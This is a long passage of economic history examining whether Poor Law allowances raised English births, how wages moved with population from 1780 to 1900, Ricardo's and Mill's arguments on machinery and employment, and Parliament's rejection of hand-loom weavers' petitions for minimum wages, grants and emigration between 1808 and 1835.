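Malthus doubted the size of the effect. In 1803 he conceded that, judging by the number of marriages, the Poor Laws "do not encourage marriage so much as might be expected from theory". In 1807 he gave the shortage of cottages as the main reason, since a couple with nowhere to live had to wait to marry.

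Modern historians have tested the claim with parish records. In 1980 James Huzel published three comparisons:

- He looked at births, marriages and infant deaths in 22 parishes before and after they abolished allowances.
- He compared 11 parishes in Kent that topped up wages and paid child allowances with 18 that did neither.
- He sorted 49 Kent parishes into five groups by their policy on child allowances.

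All three were evidence against Malthus. Parishes with allowances tended to have fewer births and marriages and more infant deaths. Births and marriages rose in most of the parishes that abolished allowances after they did so. Huzel concluded that historians should turn Malthus's claim "on its head".

Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, objected that Huzel had ignored everything else that affects births. A parish might have stopped paying allowances because wages had risen, and higher wages could also have led to more marriages. Boyer used records from the same source for 214 parishes in twelve south-eastern counties. He measured births per hundred families in 1826–30 and used a regression to separate the effect of allowances from those of labourers' income, population density, housing, infant deaths, cottage industry and plots of land.

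Parishes usually paid 1s 6d a week for each child from the third, fourth or fifth onwards. For one child, this came to £3.9 a year, about 14 per cent of a farm labourer's earnings. The table shows what the allowance for the first eligible child was worth over its whole duration, assuming that births were two and a half years apart and that payments stopped when the eldest child reached ten. Boyer ran the regression in two forms and preferred the one that corrects for errors in the count of births, which also affect the measure of infant deaths.

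| Allowance begins with | Value, as share of a year's earnings | Extra births, simpler version | Extra births, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third child | 63% | 13% | 25% |
| Fourth child | 34% | 11% | 17% |
| Fifth child or later | 0% | 9% | 17% |

Boyer's design is better than Huzel's, but the bottom row is a problem. Under these rules, a family with five children would usually have received nothing, or about 27 per cent of a year's earnings if the age limit was twelve. Yet the preferred version shows as large an effect as for allowances that began with the fourth child. Boyer suggests that such parishes may have paid for older children, or that parents may have had children closer together to qualify, but he had no data to check either idea. Something else about parishes that paid allowances may explain part of the difference. For example, they may have had more young couples,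 which Boyer could not check because the 1831 census did not record ages.

He tested whether high birth rates had caused parishes to adopt allowances and found no sign of it. The test used the share of men in farming and the distance from London to predict which parishes paid allowances. Distance was a weak predictor, and farming may have affected births directly, so the result is not strong evidence.

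Boyer applies his estimates to the whole country and calculates that allowances raised the English birth rate by 14.2 per cent in 1824 and 8.7 per cent in 1832. But the estimates come from rural parishes in the south-east, which are a weak basis for a national figure. Lancashire, Staffordshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire had higher birth rates than the south-east in 1821, and industrial work for the young is at least as likely as poor relief to explain this. Allowances probably raised births somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

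Relief may also have increased the population by keeping children alive. In Boyer's data, parishes with more generous allowances had fewer infant deaths, the opposite of Huzel's finding. *The new poor law and the health of the population* (2026) estimates that the cuts in relief after 1834 raised deaths among rural children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent. Malthus counted such deaths as part of the misery he said he wanted to reduce.

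Even Boyer's figures imply that population responds too slowly to cancel the gain from relief within a displaced weaver's working life. He finds that a 10 per cent rise in labourers' income increased births by 4.4 per cent. At a birth rate of about 40 per thousand, roughly the level of the 1820s, that adds fewer than two births a year for every thousand people. If deaths did not change, the population would take more than fifty years to become 10 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Allowances as widespread as those of 1824 would produce the same increase in about seventeen years, but the children would still have to grow up before they competed for work. By comparison, the number of hand-loom weavers fell by more than three-quarters in the sixteen years from 1831 to 1847.

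### Population and wages from 1780 to 1900

The population principle also requires that more people mean lower wages. England had about 7 million people in 1781 and 15 million in 1841. England and Wales together had about 16 million in 1841 and 32.5 million in 1901. The population therefore roughly doubled in each of two sixty-year periods, but wages behaved very differently. Allen compared them with output per worker in an article of 2009:

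| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Slightly more than doubled | Doubled |
| Output per worker | +46% | +90% |
| Real wage | +12% | +123% |

Allen named the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's factory towns in 1845. Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New machinery and growing cities required heavy investment, so the owners of capital took a larger share of national income. They saved part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

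Other historians dispute the size of the pause. Allen relied on the wage index that Charles Feinstein used in 1998 to argue that the living standards of working-class families rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's series for building workers shows a larger rise. Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that labour's share of national income hardly changed, because wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced. He attributed the slow growth of wages mainly to slow productivity growth.

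A follower of Malthus could cite the pause, when output per worker rose by almost half and the population doubled but the ordinary worker gained very little. Somebody writing in 1834 had good reason to believe the theory. Population growth probably did hold wages back, particularly while the Corn Laws restricted grain imports between 1815 and 1846. But that is a much weaker claim than the one Malthus's followers used against relief. If the demand for labour had not grown at least as fast as the population, wages would have fallen heavily. Instead they rose a little, and after 1840 they more than doubled while the population doubled again. Imports also removed the limit that British farmland had set on the food supply, and by 1900 most of the country's wheat came from abroad.

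Then the link between wages and births reversed. In England and Wales the birth rate fell from about 36 per thousand people in 1876 to under 29 in 1900, while real wages rose. Boyer, who defends Malthus's argument about allowances, accepts that Malthusian models cannot explain this decline. He lists other explanations, including the end of child labour, fewer infant deaths, the spread of literacy and the rising cost of a mother's time.

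Married couples were choosing to have fewer children. Malthus had rejected this solution in 1817, when he condemned all artificial means of limiting births within marriage. He feared that if couples could choose the size of their families "by a wish", people would become lazy and the population would never reach its proper size.

This may partly have been the exception Ricardo and Mill had hoped for, in which workers acquired a higher standard of comfort. But real wages had been rising since the 1840s, some thirty years before the birth rate began to fall, so smaller families cannot have made the rise possible. This defence also makes the theory compatible with almost any evidence. If workers respond to better pay by having more children, the population principle explains it, and if they have fewer, the standard of comfort does. A theory that allows both results gives a government no reason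 to expect relief to fail.

### What survives for earlier centuries

Malthus's account fits the centuries before 1800 better than those after. Real wages rose after the Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in the fourteenth century, and fell when the population recovered in the sixteenth. In Clark's series, building workers' real wages have no upward trend over the six centuries before 1800. Technology improved so slowly that population growth could absorb the gains.

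Births also appear to have responded to income. Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2013) studied 270,000 births in 80,000 English families between 1540 and 1850. When real wages were higher, rich and poor couples alike had their children closer together. Studies of national totals have found much weaker signs of a response before 1800, perhaps because the totals mix families who were close to hunger with families who were not.

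The link between bad harvests and deaths weakened long before the industrial revolution. In the Middle Ages a poor harvest killed people at every level of society. From the late sixteenth century, more generous charity, and later parish relief, softened the effect.

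## Why economists expected displaced workers to find other work, and Ricardo's exception

The wages-fund doctrine and the population principle gave reasons why relief would fail. Many economists also believed that workers who lost their jobs to machines would not need relief for long. They reasoned that machines made goods cheaper and that someone would spend or invest the savings, which would create new jobs. This is the reabsorption argument, which Karl Marx called the compensation theory.

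### Two versions of the argument

Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In it he described the version he had believed for most of his career, part of which he was now withdrawing. If a machine allows the same workers to make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many, half the workers lose their jobs. But the owners of the capital that paid them still want a profit from it, so they hire the workers to make something else. Ricardo was sure that somebody would buy it because, as Smith had written, a man's stomach limits his desire for food, but nothing limits his desire for clothes, furniture and other comforts. Wages therefore stay the same and stockings are cheaper.

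McCulloch's argument relied more on customers than on employers. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, traces the argument to an article McCulloch wrote in March 1821. McCulloch imagined machinery that cut the price of cotton goods by nine-tenths and let a tenth of the labour make the old quantity. He expected people to buy so much more cotton that the trade would employ more workers than before. If they did not, they would spend the money they saved on other goods, and the trades that made those goods would hire the displaced workers. Once the workers had time to move, labour would be "in as great request as ever".

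Ricardo's version requires that the employer's fund for wages remain intact after he buys the machine. McCulloch's requires that spending on goods be enough to create jobs, which Mill later denied when he argued that demand for commodities is not demand for labour. Neither version covers how long the move to other work takes, or what a man earns afterwards if his skill has become worthless.

### The example of spinning

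Recent experience supported the argument. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the Hammonds' observation that cotton workers stopped resisting spinning machinery after the riots of 1779, because the expanding trade soon employed anyone a machine displaced. The Hammonds thought that many economists had this example in mind when they concluded that machinery would be equally painless everywhere. McCulloch certainly had it in mind when he wrote in 1820 that cheap cotton had opened a field for capital and labour "as if by enchantment", and that this had helped Britain pay for the war with France.

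Displaced workers could find other work, as hand spinners did, but the spinners' case was unusually favourable because cheap yarn created hand-loom work that they could easily take up. The power loom created no comparable opening for hand-loom weavers. Cotton factories hired more workers as cloth became cheaper, which fits McCulloch's prediction for the trade as a whole, but they preferred women and children.

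### Ricardo's £20,000

In "On Machinery", Ricardo gave an example in which the fund for wages shrinks. A capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessaries has £20,000, with £7,000 in fixed capital (buildings and tools) and £13,000 in circulating capital (the food and necessaries that support his workers for a year). He makes a 10 per cent profit of £2,000 a year and consumes it.

1. In an ordinary year, his workers produce necessaries worth £15,000. He takes his £2,000 and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages.
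2. The following year he sets half the workers to build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, so nobody suffers yet. The machine is worth £7,500, and the other half of the workers produce necessaries worth £7,500.
3. At the end of that year he owns £7,000 of old fixed capital, the £7,500 machine and £7,500 of necessaries. After he takes his £2,000 profit, his capital is still £20,000. But only £5,500 of it can pay wages.
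4. From then on, the remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year, which replaces the £5,500 and leaves him the same £2,000.

| | Before the machine | While workers build it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid in the year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

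At a wage of £25 a year, the employer in Ricardo's example would have employed 520 people before the machine and 220 afterwards. Ricardo argued that employers care about the net produce, which goes to profits and rent, while workers depend on the gross produce, which also includes their wages. He had assumed that the two always rose together, but now thought that the net produce could rise while the gross produce fell. He concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

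Ricardo had used the wages fund to show that machines could harm workers. In his example, people lose their jobs because their employer has produced a machine instead of the food that would have supported them. Anyone who told the weavers that wages depended on the ratio of circulating capital to workers had to accept that converting circulating capital into fixed capital would lower that ratio. Senior accepted this in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), where he restated Ricardo's example as the first of two cases in which machinery could hurt labourers. In the second, the machine consumes what labourers would have consumed. Ricardo had also given an example of this, in which a farmer dismisses fifty of his hundred men and uses their food to feed horses.

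The example has a gap, since a capitalist who makes £2,000 with or without the machine has no reason to build it. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, show that the example can work if the machine suits only one grade of land and that grade is not the worst in use. The worst land in use sets the rate of profit for everyone. The first farmer to consider the machine expects an extra profit, but once it is in use, competition for the land it suits passes the gain to the landlord as higher rent, and profits return to 10 per cent. Employment falls exactly as in Ricardo's figures. The landlords' extra spending could create other jobs, but in this reconstruction their rents would have to rise from £1,100 to £9,350 to replace all the jobs lost. The assumptions are narrow, though Freni and Salvadori argue that they serve to isolate the effect and do not show that it is rare.

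### Barton and Ricardo's change of mind

John Barton had already set out much of this argument in an 1817 pamphlet, whose main passages Marx quotes in *Theories of Surplus Value*. Barton held that the demand for labour grew with circulating capital and not with fixed capital. He guessed that a piece of British muslin required at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar piece of Indian muslin, and at most a hundredth as much circulating capital. On his view, a nation could put a whole year's savings into machines and buildings without employing any more workers once they were finished. Ricardo praised the pamphlet in a footnote in 1821, but he thought that any increase in capital would raise the demand for labour at least a little. In another respect he went further than Barton, as Marx noted, by arguing that machines could make existing workers redundant and not only slow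 the growth of jobs.

Ricardo had resisted this conclusion for years. When Barton wrote to him in 1817, he replied that no new machinery entirely replaced human labour. In 1819 he told the Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, by the economist Piero Sraffa, recounts how Ricardo then persuaded McCulloch to take the same view. In January 1820 McCulloch reviewed Barton's pamphlet and agreed that the first effect of new fixed capital was to lower wages. Ricardo wrote to correct him, insisting that machinery never caused wages to fall. In March 1821, two months before Ricardo's new chapter went on sale, McCulloch announced in print that no improvement in machinery could possibly reduce the demand for labour.

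There are several explanations of why Ricardo changed his mind:

- **The weavers' distress.** Acemoglu and Johnson think events probably persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819, when weavers were protesting about their wages. In August of that year troops broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.
- **Malthus's book.** In the autumn of 1820 Ricardo wrote detailed notes on Malthus's *Principles*, which quoted Barton. In them he wrote that capital invested in machinery would create little extra demand for labour, and he asked whether replacing men with horses would harm the working classes.
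- **A dinner.** A guest named Mallet recorded in his diary that he had raised an objection at Ricardo's table in about 1820, and that Ricardo later told him this had led to the chapter.

The dates support the explanation that Ricardo changed his mind through his notes on Malthus. Sraffa finds that Ricardo apparently still held his old view on 29 November 1820, and that Malthus knew by 12 March 1821 that Ricardo had given it up. The protests of 1819 cannot have been enough by themselves, because Ricardo was still defending machinery against McCulloch in March 1820. The protests may have made him readier to reconsider, but nobody has found a letter or speech in which he says so, and his chapter on machinery does not mention weavers or power looms. Mallet's story is compatible with the explanation based on the notes, since a remark at dinner could have sent Ricardo back to Barton's argument.

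### McCulloch's protest

McCulloch wrote to Ricardo on 5 June 1821 that a public recantation would convince people that political economy was "a fabric without a foundation". He wrote that if Ricardo was right, the laws against the Luddites, who had smashed machines in the previous decade, were a disgrace. He accused Ricardo of joining Malthus and the Swiss economist Sismondi, who both feared that an economy could produce more than people would buy.

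Ricardo replied that Malthus thought machines would produce too much, while he himself thought they might reduce production. McCulloch apologised for the mistake and, as Ishii shows, then concentrated on a better objection. He argued that employers install a machine only if it makes goods more cheaply. If the machine also reduced the quantity of cloth, the price would have to rise, so Ricardo's case was impossible.

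Ricardo had already given an example of how price and quantity could fall together. A manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth worth £2 a yard, pays the value of 9,000 yards to his workers and keeps the other 1,000, worth £2,000. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards, and the price falls to £1 10s. He now keeps 1,500 yards, worth £2,250. Fewer people have wages to spend on cloth, so demand falls too. Ricardo agreed that this could not happen if the machine wore out in a year, because a single year's output would have to repay its whole cost. A machine that lasted ten years could be profitable while producing much less cloth. He granted that cloth might become more expensive for a time, but asked what would happen to the labourers.

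McCulloch never accepted this. In later editions of his textbook he wrote that in practice machines "never lessen, but always augment gross produce". He was right about cotton, since factories made far more cloth than hand-loom weavers ever had. But he had not shown that this must be true of every machine, or that making more cloth helped the people who used to weave it.

### Why Ricardo would not discourage machinery

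Ricardo also limited his own conclusion. He had supposed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he wrote that in practice inventions came gradually and mostly used new savings rather than capital that already employed workers. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more from the same profit, and these savings would "soon" create a fund larger than the one lost. He did not say how soon, but if the capitalist in his example saved £500 a year and reinvested the 10 per cent profit on those savings, he would need almost ten years to replace the missing £7,500.

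The power loom seems to have been the gradual kind of invention. At Allen's estimate of £4,500 for a mill of a hundred looms, the roughly 86,000 looms that Britain added between 1820 and 1833 would have cost about £3.9 million. By Wood's figures, hand-loom weavers earned about that much in 1830 alone. Spread over thirteen years, the cost was too small to have drained the national fund for wages. The weavers' pay could still fall, because they had to sell their cloth in competition with the factories. Ricardo and McCulloch were arguing about the total demand for labour, so one trade could be ruined whichever of them was right.

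Ricardo opposed any attempt by the state to discourage machinery, for two reasons. Capital that could not earn the best return in Britain would go abroad, where it would employ no British workers, whereas machines in Britain at least needed people to build and run them. A country that refused machines while others used them would also have to trade goods that took two days' labour to make for goods that took one.

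These arguments count against taxing or banning machines, but not against supporting the people whom machines displace, which the chapter does not discuss. One passage even gives a reason for such support. Ricardo observed, much as Mill later did with velvet and bricklayers, that a landlord who spends his income on servants employs more people than one who spends it on furniture. He said the same of soldiers paid by taxing people's incomes, and expected wages to fall when a war ended and taxpayers went back to buying wine. By this reasoning, a tax on luxury spending could have paid displaced weavers to build roads and raised the total demand for labour. Ricardo did not draw that conclusion, and held that income should serve the enjoyment of those entitled to it.

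### Wicksell and Samuelson

A century later the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell accepted that a machine could lower wages but denied that it could lower total output. He reasoned that displaced workers would compete for jobs and push wages down. Hand methods would then become more profitable, and employers who still used them would hire more people until everyone had work again. Ricardo had used much the same argument against McCulloch in 1820, when he wrote that if one steam engine lowered wages, nobody else would have a reason to build a second.

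Something like this happened to the hand-loom weavers, whose low pay kept many hand looms in use alongside the power loom. Wicksell's correction therefore offers workers little comfort, since they keep their jobs by accepting low wages.

The American economist Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988). He showed that a machine could reduce both wages and output even if every worker who wanted a job found one. He kept Ricardo's assumption that population adjusts until wages are at subsistence. If a machine does a labourer's work for less than it costs to keep him, wages fall below subsistence and the population shrinks until they recover. Profits and rents end up higher, but there are fewer workers and total output is smaller. This can happen in an efficient market, although Wicksell had thought it could not. Economists call a market efficient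 when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and that does not require the largest possible output.

This defence of Ricardo's logic relies on the population principle, which works over generations if it works at all, so it does little to explain what happens to a weaver in the ten years after he loses his living. Samuelson did not defend all of Ricardo's reasoning. In *La Falacia Clásica Clásica* (1994), the Spanish translation of a later article, he lists Ricardo, Barton and Mill among those who wrongly thought fixed capital bad for wages and circulating capital good for them. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* (2007) calls his interpretation of Ricardo's chapter highly questionable, because he would not allow for lasting unemployment in a competitive economy. Ricardo did write of people "thrown out of employment", which is hard to fit into a model where everyone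 finds work at some wage.

### Mill's duty of care

Mill accepted Ricardo's exception in his *Principles* and illustrated it with his own example. A farmer pays his labourers 2,000 quarters of corn, and they produce 2,400. He then spends half his corn on a permanent improvement to the land. Afterwards he can pay only half as many labourers, but a harvest of 1,500 quarters will satisfy him, because it replaces his remaining 1,000 and raises his profit from 400 quarters to 500. If he saved the extra 100 quarters every year, he would replace the 1,000 he spent in ten years, or in about six if he also saved the profit on what he added. Mill thought that the clearance of small farmers from the Scottish Highlands, and the change from crops to cattle in Ireland after the famine, were real examples of Ricardo's exception.

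Mill also rejected McCulloch's answer that consumers who pay less for cloth have money for other things. He pointed out that producing those things takes capital, and the machine has not released any. The displaced workers also have less to spend. He admitted that the cotton trade employed many more people than it had before machinery. But if the capital that paid them had come out of other trades, workers as a whole had gained nothing from the transfer.

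Even so, Mill doubted that machinery often harmed the working class as a whole, even temporarily. Owners usually paid for improvements out of the yearly growth of capital, and countries that could afford expensive machines were countries where capital was growing fast. The railway boom of 1845 was the closest Britain had come to an exception. Mill thought that if companies had built every line Parliament approved on time, they would probably have cut into the funds that paid wages, but they could not raise the money easily enough to do so. He was certain that workers gained in the long run.

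Mill still thought governments should help the workers who lost out. If investment in machinery ever did seriously reduce the funds for wages, he wanted legislators to slow that investment, a step Ricardo had ruled out. Even improvements that did no harm overall almost always threw some group out of work, and he wrote that "there cannot be a more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than the people sacrificed to progress. Mill believed in the wages fund when he wrote this, so accepting the doctrine did not by itself mean opposing relief. By the time he published it in 1848, few hand-loom weavers were left to benefit.

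## How Parliament refused aid to hand-loom weavers, 1808 to 1841

By the time Mill called displaced workers a proper object of the legislator's care, cotton weavers had been petitioning Parliament for forty years. They and their supporters asked for a minimum wage, a grant of money, passages to North America and lower taxes. Between 1808 and 1841 Parliament held repeated inquiries and turned down each request.

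### The minimum wage and the grant, 1808 to 1811

On 19 May 1808 George Rose, a minister, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill setting minimum piece rates for cotton weavers. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he admitted that he was not convinced a minimum wage was right, but he was acting because the weavers wanted one and, he said, their employers agreed. Cunningham points out in *The Industrial Revolution* that the tone had changed since 1795, when members discussed a minimum-wage bill with some sympathy.

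Most of the members who spoke in 1808 expected the bill to cost weavers their jobs. Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, said that a minimum wage would not create more work, and that employers would keep only their best men. Sir Robert Peel, a large cotton manufacturer and the father of the future prime minister, blamed the distress on the closing of foreign markets during the war with France. Davies Giddy, who opposed the weavers' requests for years, thought that high wages had once drawn too many people into the trade, and that a minimum would encourage parents to bring up still more children as weavers. Rose withdrew the bill. A select committee that year unanimously judged a minimum "wholly inadmissible in principle" and impossible to put into practice.

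When another petition arrived in February 1809, Giddy argued, according to Hansard, that the House would be kind to dismiss it at once, because the sooner the petitioners gave up hope, the less time and money they would waste. Perceval agreed that Parliament could not grant the request but thought a dismissal would look harsh, so the House accepted the petition and did nothing.

Trade was much worse in 1811. Hansard prints a petition from Manchester with more than 40,000 signatures. The petitioners asked Parliament to make peace and to revoke the Orders in Council, wartime restrictions on shipping that had led the United States to cut off trade with Britain. If neither was possible, they wanted some other quick relief. In Bolton a third of the looms stood idle, and weavers who had work earned an average of no more than 5s a week.

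Peel now suggested public money. He argued that even a moderate sum would give weavers time to find out whether their trade would recover or they needed another one. Rose answered that a weavers' delegate had proposed £100,000 while putting the number of sufferers at 500,000 (Hansard, 5 June). That works out at four shillings each. Rose concluded that a grant was hopeless, although it followed only that £100,000 was too little.

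The House appointed a committee, whose report appears in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*. The committee rejected any interference with wages or with entry to the trade and, "above all", grants. It argued, without giving figures, that money for one class of people in temporary distress would do no good, would raise unlimited expectations and would probably upset "the equilibrium of labour and of employment" among different trades. The last objection is reasonable when a trade is shrinking permanently, because support may keep people in it. It is a poor objection to relief in a slump that the committee itself called temporary, since employers would want the same workers back when orders returned.

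On 24 June the Commons postponed the report to a date after the session ended. Colonel Stanley, who had asked for the committee, told members that 25,400 people in and around Manchester had received parish relief that year. According to Hansard, Giddy replied that people in a declining trade could only accept lower prices or find other work, and that the House needed to extinguish any other hope.

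### The emigration plan of 1827

In 1811 members of Parliament had blamed the war for the weavers' distress, and by the mid-1820s they were also blaming machines. In a December 1826 speech recorded in Hansard, one member told the Commons that the improved power loom was perhaps the chief cause of the distress and was beyond Parliament's reach. He added that hand weavers could not be turned into power-loom weavers, so they were competing hopelessly at ever lower wages.

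The Select Committee on Emigration came closest to getting the weavers public money. It held that a commercial country should protect labour-saving inventions, and it praised the weavers for accepting this more readily than anyone could have expected. But it thought their case was exceptional, because other trades were full. A charity, the Manufacturers' Relief Committee, offered £25,000 towards emigration if the Select Committee could find another £50,000. The £75,000 would have taken more than 1,200 families to the North American colonies and fed and settled them there, at about £60 a family. Even if each family had two weavers, the plan would have removed only about one in a hundred of the trade.

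George Canning, the prime minister, withheld the £50,000 on 21 May 1827. He reported that trade had improved and that "all willing hands" had work, though wages were still low. According to Hansard, he had asked members of the committee whether they still wanted the money, given the "great impolicy" of using large public grants to relieve temporary and local distress. They said they did not. Yet their own report had found little hope that a revival of trade would bring back the weavers' work. If that finding was correct, a few months of better trade did not justify dropping the plan.

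The committee had worried about population growth, which Canning did not mention. One speaker in Hansard explained that the committee wanted no money spent on removing people until there was a way to stop others from filling the "vacuum" they left. Malthus, who gave evidence to the committee in 1827, thought that emigration could relieve distress for a while, but that the population would grow back unless something prevented it.

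This was the population principle in its most direct form, and it applied poorly to the hand-loom weavers. A child born because a family had emigrated would not be weaving for years, and by then power looms would be doing more of the work. The more immediate danger was that Irish immigrants or other weavers' children would take over the empty looms. This was a problem of entry into one trade, and the government could have reduced it by also helping people into other trades.

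The committee's Third Report, as summarised by Banbury Museum, recommended assisted emigration for paupers who went voluntarily. Parishes would contribute only if they could show that they would benefit. This offered little to the weaving districts, where the committee had already found local funds nearly exhausted.

### The select committee and Fielden's bill

In 1834 John Maxwell, the member for Lanarkshire, asked for a select committee on the hand-loom weavers. Charles Poulett Thomson, president of the Board of Trade and a member for Manchester, opposed it. He expected the inquiry to encourage demand for local boards to regulate wages. The House outvoted the government by 70 to 42.

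Robert Torrens, the economist who thought that workers acting together might raise wages at the expense of profits, supported Maxwell. He doubted that wage boards would help, but he argued that when new machinery made the country richer, it was "bound, in some shape or other, to afford assistance" to the people the machinery ruined. In the same speech, reported by Hansard, he compared a hand loom to poor farmland. Parliament kept out foreign corn partly because free trade would ruin those who farmed the worst land, and he saw no reason to treat people with inferior looms less generously.

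Sir Daniel Sandford, the member for Paisley, had a local example of wage regulation. In 1829 the town's manufacturers signed an agreement on minimum prices for weaving a few common fabrics, and in 1830 they raised them. Sandford wanted boards of masters and weavers to adjust rates like these when demand changed, with some outsiders to settle disputes. He and William Gillon, another Scottish member, also denied that supply and demand explained the weavers' pay. Work was plentiful in 1834, they said, and the price of cloth had risen, but wages had hardly moved. Weavers lived in scattered villages and could not organise, whereas tailors and shoemakers with irregular work earned several times as much. Smith had similarly observed that masters could usually hold out longer than their men.

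The committee sat again in 1835 and recommended a bill drafted by John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and the MP for Oldham. The bill would have set legal wage rates in each district, and its supporters stressed that manufacturers would choose them. Gillon said the purpose was to take the power to set wages from employers who cut them to the lowest point and give it to "respectable and opulent manufacturers". Only 25 of the committee's 67 members were present for the final vote, which was 15 to 10 in favour.

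On 28 July 1835 Maxwell asked leave to introduce the bill. The Commons refused by 129 votes to 41, so it never examined the bill's details. Hansard's account of the debate favours the opponents in one respect. John Bowring, a free trader who had voted against the bill in committee, supplied a corrected text of his long speech, while the reporters found Fielden's "quite inaudible".

### The arguments against the bill

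Thomson and Bowring spoke against the bill, along with Joseph Hume, a Radical who had been a friend of Ricardo, and Edward Baines, a newspaper owner and MP for Leeds. They made five main arguments.

| Argument | Speakers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Capital would leave the trade | Bowring, Hume | Customers will not pay more for hand-woven cloth, or employers have a cheaper way to make it |
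| Too many people compete for the work | Bowring, Baines | New workers can enter weaving easily |
| Nobody could enforce the law | Bowring | Weavers and employers both gain by evading it |
| Other trades would demand the same | Thomson, Bowring, Baines | Parliament could not stop at one trade |
| False hope is cruel | Thomson, Hume | The bill would fail for some other reason |

The argument about capital sounds most like the wages-fund doctrine. Bowring predicted that the bill would "withdraw capital from hand-loom weaving" and give the power loom a new advantage. Hume said that Parliament might make manufacturers pay 6s 6d a week instead of 5s 6d, but asked whether it could make the public pay the difference. Neither argument depends on a fixed fund for wages. Capital that moved from hand looms to power looms would still pay wages, though to different people, and Hume's question was about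 how much cloth customers would buy at a higher price. Nobody in the debate made the wages-fund doctrine's own objection, that a minimum wage in one trade comes at the expense of workers in other trades.

Bowring and Baines came nearer to Malthus when they spoke of overcrowding, but they meant the number of people who took up weaving, while the population principle is about births. Bowring described weaving as perhaps the lowest grade of factory work, which women, children and new Irish arrivals could quickly learn on a cheap loom. He said that no list of prices had ever held wages up for long when there were too many workers. Baines blamed the weavers for teaching their children the trade. He advised them to put their children into other jobs and said nothing about having fewer.

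On enforcement, Bowring told members that if the legal rate were 10s, a starving weaver who could find work only at 9s would take it. If trade improved, a master who needed men would offer 11s, whatever the law said. He added that cloth varied so much in length, width and quality that a dishonest employer could always find a way round the list. The 11s example was a mistake if the rates were minimums, since employers could then legally pay more. The 9s example was much stronger, because weavers would have had a reason to help their employers break the law.

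Bowring supported this with three cases. At Coventry, manufacturers and weavers had agreed on a list of prices, but a witness told an earlier committee that employers broke it within a week. In the Spitalfields district of London, magistrates had fixed silk weavers' wages under Acts that Parliament later repealed. Silk handkerchiefs called bandanas cost 4s 8d to 5s 3d to weave there and 3s to 3s 6d in Manchester, so the work left London. The third case was Lyons, where Bowring had been during the recent uprising. The authorities had approved a list of minimum prices for silk weaving, and many employers refused to pay them or stopped giving out work. The weavers then took up arms and seized the town.

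He blamed the bloodshed at Lyons on the attempt to fix wages. But by his own account, the weavers rose after employers broke the wage agreement, so the case supports enforcing a wage list at least as well as it supports having none. Spitalfields shows that a wage law covering only one district can drive work elsewhere. Fielden's bill was wider, but its rates would have varied from place to place, so it could still have moved work to the areas with the lowest rates.

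The most sweeping objection was that fixing weavers' wages would set a precedent. Thomson said Parliament would then have to fix everyone's wages and the price of every article. Bowring foresaw official rates for servants, ploughmen and ditchers, and Baines expected farm labourers to apply the following year. None of them explained why Parliament could not help one trade and refuse the next. Parliament had regulated wages in Spitalfields for decades without extending the system to the whole country, and it did not legislate for minimum wages in other low-paid trades until 1909.

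The objection that the bill would raise false hopes holds only if the bill would have failed, and in that case the other arguments are enough to reject it. The objection was more useful against inquiries, because a minister could refuse to look for a remedy on the ground that an inquiry would raise expectations. Thomson used it this way in 1834 and 1837. Torrens sensibly replied that weavers would give up a mistaken plan more willingly after a fair hearing.

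Thomson and Bowring also appealed to liberty. Bowring said that a man's labour was his own property, and that a law fixing its price took away his right to sell it on his own terms. He read to the House from the reports of 1808 and 1811 to show that earlier committees had agreed, but left out the paragraph in the 1811 report that condemned grants of money.

Members had used four of the five arguments by 1811, before Ricardo published his *Principles* and before McCulloch had any influence, so the wages-fund doctrine cannot have been their source, though Smith may well have been. By 1835 political economy had more prestige, and members cited it as a general presumption against interference. A Mr Richards praised Thomson because his principles agreed with political economy. Even George Robinson, who voted for the bill, conceded that a minimum wage was "most absurd" and contrary to sound political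 economy.

### The weavers of Dacca

Bowring's most striking example came from Bengal. The East India Company had once received between six and eight million pieces of Indian cotton cloth a year. The number fell to little more than one million, and then the trade almost stopped. The United States took nearly 800,000 pieces from India in 1800 and fewer than 4,000 in 1830. Portugal's imports fell from a million to 20,000 over the same period. Bowring attributed the decline to cheaper English power-loom cloth. Many weavers in the Dacca district starved, and most of the rest went into other work, mainly farming. He asked whether Fielden's bill, "or a thousand such Bills", could have kept up wages there.

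A minimum wage could not help a weaver when nobody ordered his cloth, so the comparison with Dacca was a fair warning to British weavers who made the same goods as the power loom. But it did not justify refusing to support people while they changed trades. Bowring called a change of occupation the only possible remedy, yet by his own account many people in Dacca had died before they could find other work.

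### The case for the weavers

Maxwell's best argument was that the weavers could not move into other work, as opponents told them to. The farming districts already had too many labourers and were sending people abroad. Skilled trades had formed unions partly to limit their own numbers. Maxwell imagined their members telling a weaver that they pitied him but that letting him in would drag them down to his level. The Emigration Committee had found the same shortage of openings eight years earlier.

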